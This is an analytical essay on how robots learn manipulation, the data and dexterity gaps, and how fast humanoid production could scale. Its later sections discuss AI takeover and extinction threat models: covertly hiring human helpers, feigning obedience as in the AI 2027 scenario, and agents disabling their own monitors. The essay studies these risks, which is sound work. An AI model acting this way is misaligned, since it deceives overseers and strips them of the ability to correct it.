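Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in words and put out motor commands, usually several times a second. Developers typically start with a model trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The internet data can teach the model what a cup looks like and where cups belong, but not how to pick one up.

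In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A generalist policy is meant for many tasks, and developers can train one in several ways.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the position of every joint and the view from several cameras. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the work to puppeteering. Operators often repeat a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate them.

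Filming people at work is cheaper than teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks describes how Tesla moved away from teleoperation in 2025 and gave workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras to record tasks such as folding a T-shirt. Figure also announced that it would train its humanoid robots on first-person video. But flat video doesn't show a finger's exact position in three dimensions or how hard it pressed.

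**Simulation.** A robot in a computer simulation can practise thousands of times faster than a real one and never breaks anything. According to Goldberg, this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but poorly for handling objects. This helps explain why robots can do acrobatics in videos but still struggle with the washing-up. Whether a grip holds depends on friction, tiny bends in the material and the exact points of contact, which are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

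In **reinforcement learning**, the robot tries a task, receives a score and adjusts its policy to score higher. Unlike imitation, this lets a robot become better than its teachers and learn from its own failures. But real attempts take time, and someone has to reset the objects and decide what counts as success.

Developers usually combine several of these methods because each makes up for a weakness in another. For example, a policy can learn the basics of a task from demonstrations and then improve through practice.

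### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal Science Robotics in August 2025 that robots lack the data that made chatbots possible. He cited an estimate by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training robots requires video paired with motor commands, and the largest dataset he knew of from people controlling robots remotely held about one year's worth. It took them less than a year to collect, so at that rate a dataset as large as a chatbot's would take about 100,000 years.

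That calculation assumes that nobody speeds up. A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. If each robot records 20 hours a day, the time needed depends almost entirely on the number of robots:

| Robots | Hours recorded per year | Time to record 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 730,000 | 1,200 years |
| 10,000 | 73 million | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 730 million | 1.2 years |

The growth rate of data collection matters just as much. If the world collected one year of data in the first year and doubled its pace every year, it would pass a total of 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year, or in the twelfth if the pace tripled every year.

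Large technology companies could also pay for this much teleoperation if they were confident that it would work. At $20 an hour for operators, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, less than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Ten thousand robots at an assumed $100,000 each would add $1 billion, plus repairs.

Goldberg recommends starting robots on narrow jobs instead of waiting for such a dataset. Conventional engineering would make them reliable, and they would collect data as they work. His main examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, far more than the largest teleoperated dataset. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, but the machines do show that robots' commercial work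 can fund the collection of training data.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon. He draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, which holds that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to outperform systems built on human expertise. Other roboticists disagree about how much data alone can achieve. *Science Robotics* published a debate alongside Goldberg's article, and *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* describes roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich considering whether robots mainly need more data or better engineering.

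### Why more data may not be enough

The figure of 100,000 years is for the data a chatbot used, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as much. It may need much less. A twenty-year-old has had only twenty years of experience, although people also inherit abilities that evolved, and a vision-language-action model starts with some knowledge from the internet. But a robot may need more if much of its data is repetitive or leaves out something important.

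Repetition already limits the usefulness of robot data. Factories have thousands of robots that work around the clock, but a robot that makes the same weld all day generates almost the same recording each time. Ambi's 22 years of data cover a huge variety of parcels but only a few kinds of work. For a general-purpose robot, an hour in each of a thousand kitchens would probably be more useful than a thousand hours in one. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published that January, describes the data shortage as especially severe for manipulation and dexterity.

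Data from one robot may also be of limited use to another. Robot hands differ in size, strength and number of fingers, so motor commands that work for one hand can fail on another. If companies change their designs every year, some of their old data will become less useful.

Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot and has built humanoid robots since 1992, has a more basic objection. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, because human dexterity depends on touch and video doesn't capture it.

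In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match from the table and needed four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Fifteen families of nerve cells are known to be involved in touch. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it.

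Robot hands have very little of this. Most industrial robots use suction cups or two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has pointed out that people who teach robots by teleoperation have the same handicap. They usually feel no force at the robot's wrist and have no sense of touch. They can do little with its fingers except open and close the hand, and Holson estimates that they are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, which may be why publicity videos so often show robots doing it. Holson proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

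The match experiment is convincing evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but it doesn't prove that touch is necessary. The woman still lit the match, even though she had no time to adapt to her numb fingertips. A robot could compensate for a lack of touch with cameras in its hand and grippers that suit the task. The lack of touch is a bigger problem for companies that want a robot to do every manual job, because they can't choose only tasks that don't need it.

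Brooks also disputes Sutton's lesson. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to present each to a computer. Speech systems, for example, split sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Image systems used networks that could recognise an object anywhere in a picture, a design inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

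This seems right about touch, but his examples suggest that such problems can be solved. Later image systems matched the older networks with much less built-in structure once they had enough data. For touch, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has attached a robot hand to a glove, so that a person can guide it through a task while its sensors record what it touches. Brooks calls this a step beyond video, though a long way from capturing everything a human hand does.

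### What robots could do in 2026

Tests suggest that robots can become quite good at tasks they have practised, but much of this skill doesn't carry over to new ones. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots on tasks that combine moving around with handling objects. Each policy had 20 attempts at every task it had trained on and 10 at every unfamiliar task or scene.

The XR-1 policy did best on unfamiliar tasks, but it succeeded only 25.2% of the time on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. Success rates were lower still in unfamiliar scenes, where the best policy averaged 15.5%. Every home is an unfamiliar scene when a robot first arrives, so these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell household robots soon.

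The policies did relatively well in new scenes after training on longer demonstrations that combined walking and handling. *LocoManiLab* suggests that these demonstrations gave the policies a wider range of viewpoints and situations to learn from. If so, the variety of the training data matters as well as the amount.

Practice can help robots cope with smaller changes. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on a real robot with two tasks, moving a carrot from a moving conveyor to a plate and moving a shuttlecock to a plate. The table compares a policy trained on examples with one that also had two rounds of reinforcement learning.

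| Task | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot, all trials | 32 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Carrot, unfamiliar conditions | 8 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Shuttlecock, all trials | 30 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Shuttlecock, unfamiliar conditions | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Most of the improvement came in unfamiliar conditions. When the shuttlecock was in a position the robot hadn't seen in training, its successes rose from 0 of 10 to 7 of 10. On the carrot task, the robot already succeeded in 24 of 25 familiar trials before reinforcement learning, so it had almost no room to improve on those.

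This is good evidence against the idea that robots can only copy their teachers. But "unfamiliar" meant a carrot farther away or at a different angle, which is a much smaller change than a new task in a new building. There were also few trials, so a robot that succeeded in 17 of 25 could have a true success rate of about 47% to 85%.

*X2Real* (2026) explains why better measurements are scarce. A success rate on a few fixed tasks is a fair test of a robot built for those tasks, but a generalist robot's software also has to work with new objects, places, instructions and robot bodies. Testing all of these on real machines takes many trials, and laboratories use different hardware and procedures, so others can't easily reproduce the results. Simulated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they miss some physical effects that make handling objects hard.

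Researchers have begun to measure these abilities separately, which can reveal drops like XR-1's that a single average would hide. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, measures success separately on training tasks, in unseen scenes and with unseen objects, using sets of up to 64 tasks.

A company's video usually leaves out all of this information. The company chooses the task, the room and the attempt to show, and may not mention whether a person was controlling the robot. Brooks noticed that even the homes in Figure's training videos were unusually tidy. Factory announcements need similar care. The Robot Report shows a Figure 02 humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but a robot's presence in a factory doesn't show how many hours it works, how often a person steps in or whether it costs less than the worker it replaces.

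### From a good success rate to a day's work

A robot that does a one-minute task 480 times in an eight-hour shift needs to be far more reliable than a research prototype.

| Success rate per task | Failures per shift | Average working time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | About 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1 every two shifts | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | About 1 every 21 shifts | 167 hours |

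XR-1's rate on familiar tasks would put it in the top row. Proving that a robot belongs in one of the lower rows takes a lot of testing. Even 50 successes in 50 trials is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. To be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 99.9%, a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row, or 50 hours of continuous work.

Ambi's parcel-sorting machines are reliable enough to be commercially useful, though they still need a person nearby. If their 22 years of data cover all 100 million parcels, they sort about 520 an hour. Goldberg says they drop a parcel a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%.

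A robot that needs help several times an hour can still be good enough for business. If each drop takes a person two minutes to fix, one worker could look after as many as ten machines. Companies can therefore use robots long before the robots can work alone, and each year of use provides data that makes them more independent. But a robot that still needs this much help is of little use to an AI system trying to operate without people.

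Batteries limit how long humanoid robots can work, whereas industrial arms run on mains power. A humanoid that uses 500 watts on average and carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery can work for four hours before it has to recharge. A battery twice as large wouldn't quite double that, because the robot would have to carry the extra weight. Swapping batteries would solve most of the problem in a factory, so limited battery life seems more like an expense than a reason to expect decades of delay.

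Walking robots are harder to make safe around people. A stationary arm can stop where it is when something goes wrong, but a robot on two legs has to keep balancing and may fall if it loses power. Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*, reports Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Small robots are much less dangerous. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its fall releases about sixteen times the energy.

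A robot that must keep three metres away from people can't help someone out of bed or work beside them on an assembly line. Wheels avoid much of the danger, and Brooks's company uses them on its warehouse robots. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

The last common objection is cost. Computer chips became cheap because engineers could keep making their parts smaller, but a machine that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink in the same way because it needs the strength to lift them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines might be about four times as large as they need to be, which would allow the price to fall by perhaps a factor of four.

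A robot's purchase price may matter less than how many hours it works. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years. If it works 20 hours a day, it costs about $2.70 an hour before repairs and electricity. If it works only four hours a day, it costs about $13.70 an hour. Better reliability could therefore reduce the cost of robot labour by more than Brooks's fourfold cut in price would. Mass production can also make machines cheaper without making them smaller, so his estimate isn't a firm limit.

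### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a robot that has to deal with the public. Google started its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 its cars were operating in several American cities, but as Goldberg notes, they still relied on people who could log in remotely and guide them through unfamiliar situations.

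Self-driving cars took more than a decade to go from a well-funded start to the first public service, and several more years to reach other cities. The wide variety of rare situations was a large part of the difficulty, because engineers could find many of them only by driving. This supports the skeptics' view that a convincing demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

General-purpose robots could take longer to develop than self-driving cars did. A car has to avoid touching things and its computer controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking, while a kitchen robot has to touch almost everything and control many joints at once. Cars were also useful before they could drive themselves, so companies could collect data from cars with human drivers. Companies can't collect data this way from humanoid robots, which aren't useful until they can do a job.

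Other differences favour robots. A mistake at motorway speed can kill someone, while a warehouse robot that drops a parcel causes a small delay. Robots can therefore start work before they are as reliable as a car must be. Developers today also have much better AI models than Google had in 2009, and far more money.

On balance, the precedent makes promises of robot butlers within a few years look unrealistic. But it doesn't support a delay of 75 years, since the cars arrived about eleven years after the project began.

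### When experts expect capable robots

Published forecasts for robots are rarer than those for AI in general, and they describe very different achievements.

| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, according to The Robot Report | Humanoids perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers | Within a few years of 2025 |
| Concerned group, 2023 study | One robot assembles a model car | 20% chance by 2030 |
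| Skeptics, 2023 study | The same | 5% chance by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a set of tests that includes the model car | Median of October 2032 |
| Brooks | The first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After 2035 |
| Goldberg | General-purpose robots become common | Eventually, with no date |

Most of the named forecasters have a financial stake in robotics. Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, and Huang's company Nvidia makes the chips used to train such robots. Brooks's company competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, and Goldberg's sells parcel-sorting machines. These interests don't make them wrong, but the Metaculus forecasters have less at stake.

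The Metaculus date is probably a little late for the model car alone, because the same system must also pass several tests that don't involve a robot. It is also a forecast of a demonstration, while Brooks's forecast is closer to what the skeptics had in mind. Even the first profitable humanoid he predicts would be far less capable than a person. He calls it pure fantasy that humanoids will do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, "any time within decades".

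If "decades" means thirty years, such robots would still arrive around the middle of the century. Brooks and Goldberg are two of the best-known critics of the excitement about humanoids, and neither argues that capable robots won't arrive by 2100. The skeptics could still be right if they meant robots that can maintain themselves and run an economy without people, which is a much higher standard than any in the table. But they would need an argument about industry and maintenance as well as dexterity.

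These forecasts also mostly describe progress by human engineers. AI that surpassed people at almost all mental work could design better hands, build more accurate simulations and write the software to control the robots. It would still have to wait for real machines to handle real objects, but ten thousand robots could collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in twelve years. So a person who expects powerful AI by mid-century needs a special reason to think capable robots would take another fifty years.

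## Would AI need robots to endanger everyone, and how fast could they be built?

An AI system probably wouldn't need robots to take power, or even to kill a great many people, because it could get people to do the physical work. But it would need robots, or something equally capable, to keep running without people. People run the power stations, mines and chip factories that AI depends on, so a system that killed everyone today would soon stop working.

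Today's robots can't replace those people. If they became good enough, existing industry could probably build more than a million a year within about three years, but a billion robots would take much longer.

### What an AI system would need for each outcome

Arguments about robots often run together three outcomes that make different physical demands.

| Outcome | What the AI system would need | Could people do the physical work? |
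|---|---|---|
| It gains decisive power, so people can no longer overrule it | Influence over governments, companies, armed forces or essential services | Yes |
| Most people die | A way to kill on a vast scale | Yes, perhaps without knowing what they were helping to do |
| Everyone dies | The same, and a way to reach scattered survivors for years afterwards | Only for a time, because the helpers would have to die too |

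In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. For AI intentionally killing everyone, it was 12% and 0.02%. Adding the medians for accidents and misuse gives a rough total chance of extinction of 15.5% and 0.06%. On those figures, the concerned group thought extinction about half as likely as the deaths of more than 60% of humanity, and the skeptics about a seventeenth as likely. The skeptics evidently thought the last survivors would be much harder to kill than the concerned group did.

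### Why killing everyone would be hard

The most careful version of the skeptics' argument comes from a 2025 RAND study led by Michael Vermeer, who also examined ways to stop a rogue AI system worldwide. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes how his team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI system would try to cause extinction and examined only whether it could.

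People are numerous, adaptable and scattered across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A population of 800,000 would be below the 2023 study's threshold for a collapse, but it would rise back above that threshold within 23 years if it grew by 1% a year.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that the first would probably leave survivors but that it couldn't rule out extinction by either of the others. Vermeer says all of these scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out and that none could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things:

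- An objective that involves extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to carry on without people, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer's team concluded that a system would fail if it lacked any of the four, but he accepts that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

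The need to meet all four requirements is less reassuring if they are likely to be met together. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being met by 2100. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.16%. If the same advances in AI would bring all of them at once, it could be as high as 20%. These results are close to the two groups' final forecasts in the 2023 study, although there is no evidence that participants reasoned this way.

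At least three of the requirements seem related. A system capable enough to run an economy without people would probably also be good at persuading them and at taking control of machinery. Its objective is a separate matter. Vermeer's first requirement, that the system have extinction as an objective, may be too strict, because a system that took over the world's farmland for its own purposes could cause extinction without aiming for it.

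### Working through people and existing machines

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies these dangers, disputed RAND's starting point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that an AI system could first take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction by any means and at any speed, because nobody could stop it. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

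This argument supports the idea that control can require few deaths, but it does little to show that control requires little physical force, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country. An AI system without soldiers would need people to enforce its orders, and those people could change their minds.

The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three routes, when a system much more capable than people might find others. The objection is fair, but it makes the danger very hard to assess. One reader complained that the reply offered no concrete example. The Observatory calls its scenario speculative and says calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

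The two organisations disagree more directly about robots. RAND assumed in its full report that generally capable robots would have to be common before AI could use one of the three routes. The Observatory replied that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people instead. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that AI could work through people, institutions and existing machines.

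Those who say AI wouldn't need a body to get physical work done seem right. People already take jobs from employers they have never met, and a contractor who assembles one harmless-looking part may have no idea what it is for. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve before it could cause a doomsday, none of which requires a robot: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

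A large secret project would be much harder to run this way. If each helper has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, a project with 100 helpers has about a 37% chance of staying secret. With 1,000 helpers, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. An AI system could reduce the risk by telling each person very little, but then it would have to coordinate many people who didn't understand the whole task.

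Existing machines could do some of the work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that manufacturers built about 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners and most of the arms are fixed in place, so the totals are less impressive than they sound. An AI that gained access to such machines could use them for particular tasks, but it would still depend on people to maintain them.

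### When could AI do without people?

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls AI self-sufficient when it and its machines could keep growing in number without human labour, physical or mental. If everyone died of a plague, self-sufficient AI could repair its machines, keep the power stations running, mine raw materials and turn them into new chips. If an AI killed everyone before it could do this, it would run only until something important broke. Spare parts could delay that, but the AI would still need a way to install them.

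Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. They differ enormously about how soon that number could reach zero. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, give these estimates:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
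| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10% to 20% |

People disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots are of so little use. Cotra suspects that their software is a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quickly. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands, but he emphasizes durability even more. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

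Durability limits how many robots an economy can keep in service. Factories that build a million robots a year could keep five million in service if each robot lasted five years. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, the same factories could keep about 19,000 in service.

Lee's other reason for caution is that useful machines often spread slowly. He visited Starship, which makes small robots that deliver lunches along pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, although he knew of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

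Starship is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee himself says that delivering lunches isn't very profitable, and companies would have a much stronger reason to build a robot that could do most manual work. But his experience shows that a robot can work well years before it is cheap and reliable enough to use widely.

He also expects people to keep doing the last few percent of the work. A factory can bolt a specialised robot to the floor and hire someone to bring it parts, which is often cheaper than buying a humanoid. The remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile that supplies a metal the economy needs, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Automating 99% of physical work might still leave millions of people doing the rest.

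Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be for AI to acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because individual workers know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because the demand for chips makes it valuable. She also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

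Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots, because a much more capable system could direct people to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

Lee's case against AI becoming self-sufficient within ten years is stronger than Cotra's case for it, mainly because many different jobs would have to go well at once. But even Lee's median estimate for self-sufficiency is in the 2070s. A skeptic who argues that AI won't cause extinction before 2100 because it won't be self-sufficient by then has to expect self-sufficiency later than Lee does.

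### Would dependence on people postpone the danger?

An AI system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working. It is therefore unlikely to cause human extinction deliberately while it depends on them, if its goal requires it to keep running. A system with a short-lived goal might have no reason to keep itself running afterwards. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, because a person who wanted to destroy humanity might not mind destroying the AI too.

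Loss of control could still come much earlier. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 keeps appearing obedient instead of attempting a dramatic escape from its data centre. Appearing obedient brings it more responsibility and a chance to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

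In such a scenario, people would have ordinary reasons to build the robots themselves. They would want the profits, and governments would worry about falling behind their rivals. A misaligned system could become less dependent on people by doing its job well.

On this view, the need for robots delays extinction more than it delays loss of control. The extra years would still help if people could discover the problem and had the power to fix it. Robot factories are large and hard to hide, and a system that waits may be caught or replaced by a newer one with different goals. Agent-4 is caught in the scenario, but its developer doesn't immediately stop using it. People might not notice in time, though, since agents disabled their own monitors in the incidents of October 2026.

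The danger would also grow before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because a small workforce could be made up of people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. But he thinks this society would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse.

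### How many humanoid robots do factories build?

Few humanoid robots are made today, but output is growing very quickly. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while Denain and Rivière estimate that factories built about 16,000. Shipments rose to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) attributes the 19,100 figure to the research firm Smart Analytics Global.

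The true number may be somewhat higher. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* reports a similar growth rate, but it puts the largest maker, AgiBot, at about 9,700 robots and just over 43% of the market, which implies a total of about 22,500.

Humanoid shipments rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, doubling about every six months, the same rate that Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. They warn against relying on this rate because doubling is easy from such a small starting number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

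The two research firms differ on how the robots are used. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research says that more than 60% went to entertainment, performances, data collection and research. The categories may overlap, since a robot that performs in a shopping centre is also in commercial use. Until buyers report how much work their robots do, sales will be weak evidence that humanoids can replace people.

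Growth is also uneven. Liao reports in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point* that AgiBot's total output since its founding rose from 5,000 robots at the end of 2025 to 10,000 three months later. If it built the additional 5,000 in the first quarter and between 8,400 and 9,700 in the first half, its second-quarter output was no higher than its first and may have been lower.

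TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. That would be rapid growth for most industries, but output would double only about every 16 months from now on.

### From thousands of robots to a billion

If the number of robots kept doubling from 20,000, it would pass one billion after 16 doublings. That would take 16 years if the number doubled every year, or four years if it doubled every three months. The table also gives approximate times for smaller numbers.

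| Time to double | 1 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 2 years | 11 years | 25 years | 31 years |

The last doublings are much harder than the first. The first adds 20,000 robots, while the sixteenth adds more than 650 million, and all of these have to work at the same time. A company can manage the first few doublings by renting another building, but the later ones would need new mines, power stations and suppliers.

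Denain and Rivière examined how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They supposed that this happened at the end of 2027 and that human managers and workers ran the expansion. They used wartime production as one guide. American fighter-plane output grew by 25% a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and nearly tripled each year afterwards. But American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become a large industry despite massive government funding.

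New factories are the first source of delay. With unlimited money, a company could open one in China in six to nine months, but would need more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a car factory in the United States might take six to ten months. Building 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Perhaps 40,000 people would be needed to build those factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

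Most parts wouldn't be scarce, because manufacturers already make so many cameras, batteries and bearings that building a million humanoids a year would hardly affect supply. The main shortage would be of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Factories make about 3 million of one important type each year, and Denain and Rivière's typical robot uses six of that type, so the world's supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands would need many more reducers.

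Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and say more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If production reached 5 million a year at that point and then doubled every year, manufacturers would have built a billion robots in total by early 2038.

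That is about ten years after the assumed breakthrough. It is faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years only if everything goes smoothly. The estimate leaves out the time needed to replace worn-out machines, but also any help from the robots.

### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do the work of building more robots, the number of human workers no longer limits production. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) calls the growth that might follow an "industrial explosion". In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with no new technology.

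He starts with US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the buildings and equipment each one holds. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they used their output to build more capacity. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories, but an automated economy could reinvest nearly everything.

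If, for example, a set of machines can make an equal set in a year, an economy that reinvests all its output doubles every year. One that reinvests half grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure. Even with construction time included, he finds that the fully automated economy doubles in well under two years.

Binder expects the transition to be slower. Once AI can do all the mental work people do, overall production would take several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is more optimistic than Denain and Rivière's central range.

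Raw materials seem unlikely to stop this. A billion robots weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, about as much as 47 million cars, and the world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Robots use different parts from cars, so some metals could become scarce and expensive. But Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold.

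Energy is a more serious constraint on the economy than on the robots. A billion robots using 500 watts each around the clock would need about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates, and the mines, factories and data centres supporting them would need much more. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year.

Machine tools limit how quickly the process can start, because factories need them to make the parts for every other machine, including more machine tools. Toolmakers would face a sudden rush of orders, but they could use much of their early output to expand their own factories, so this looks like a delay of years rather than a permanent limit.

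The effects of permits and politics are harder to calculate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes the skeptical view that limits on compute, factory construction times and regulations would stretch the transition over decades. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment, but thinks some country would allow the robots because the profits and military advantages would be enormous. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, which introduces an interview with him, says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

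That seems too confident. A government that took three years to approve each power station could slow growth a lot without banning anything, and countries don't always copy a rival's most profitable industry. Competition makes a worldwide halt unlikely to last, but it doesn't guarantee that any country will grow as fast as possible.

Binder's calculation also depends heavily on its first assumption, that an AI system able to do every remote job could operate robots well. He thinks simple grippers would often be enough because engineers could redesign the work to suit them. Robots' difficulties with touch and unfamiliar places make this less certain. His tables also have no entry for what experienced workers know but haven't written down, so even a complete list of what a chip factory buys wouldn't be enough information to run one.

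His estimate of the cost of robot labour is optimistic too. He says a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works around the clock and is as productive as the person. If it replaced only 40 hours of human work a week, it would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Few investments pay off in half a year, though, so companies would still have a strong reason to buy such robots.

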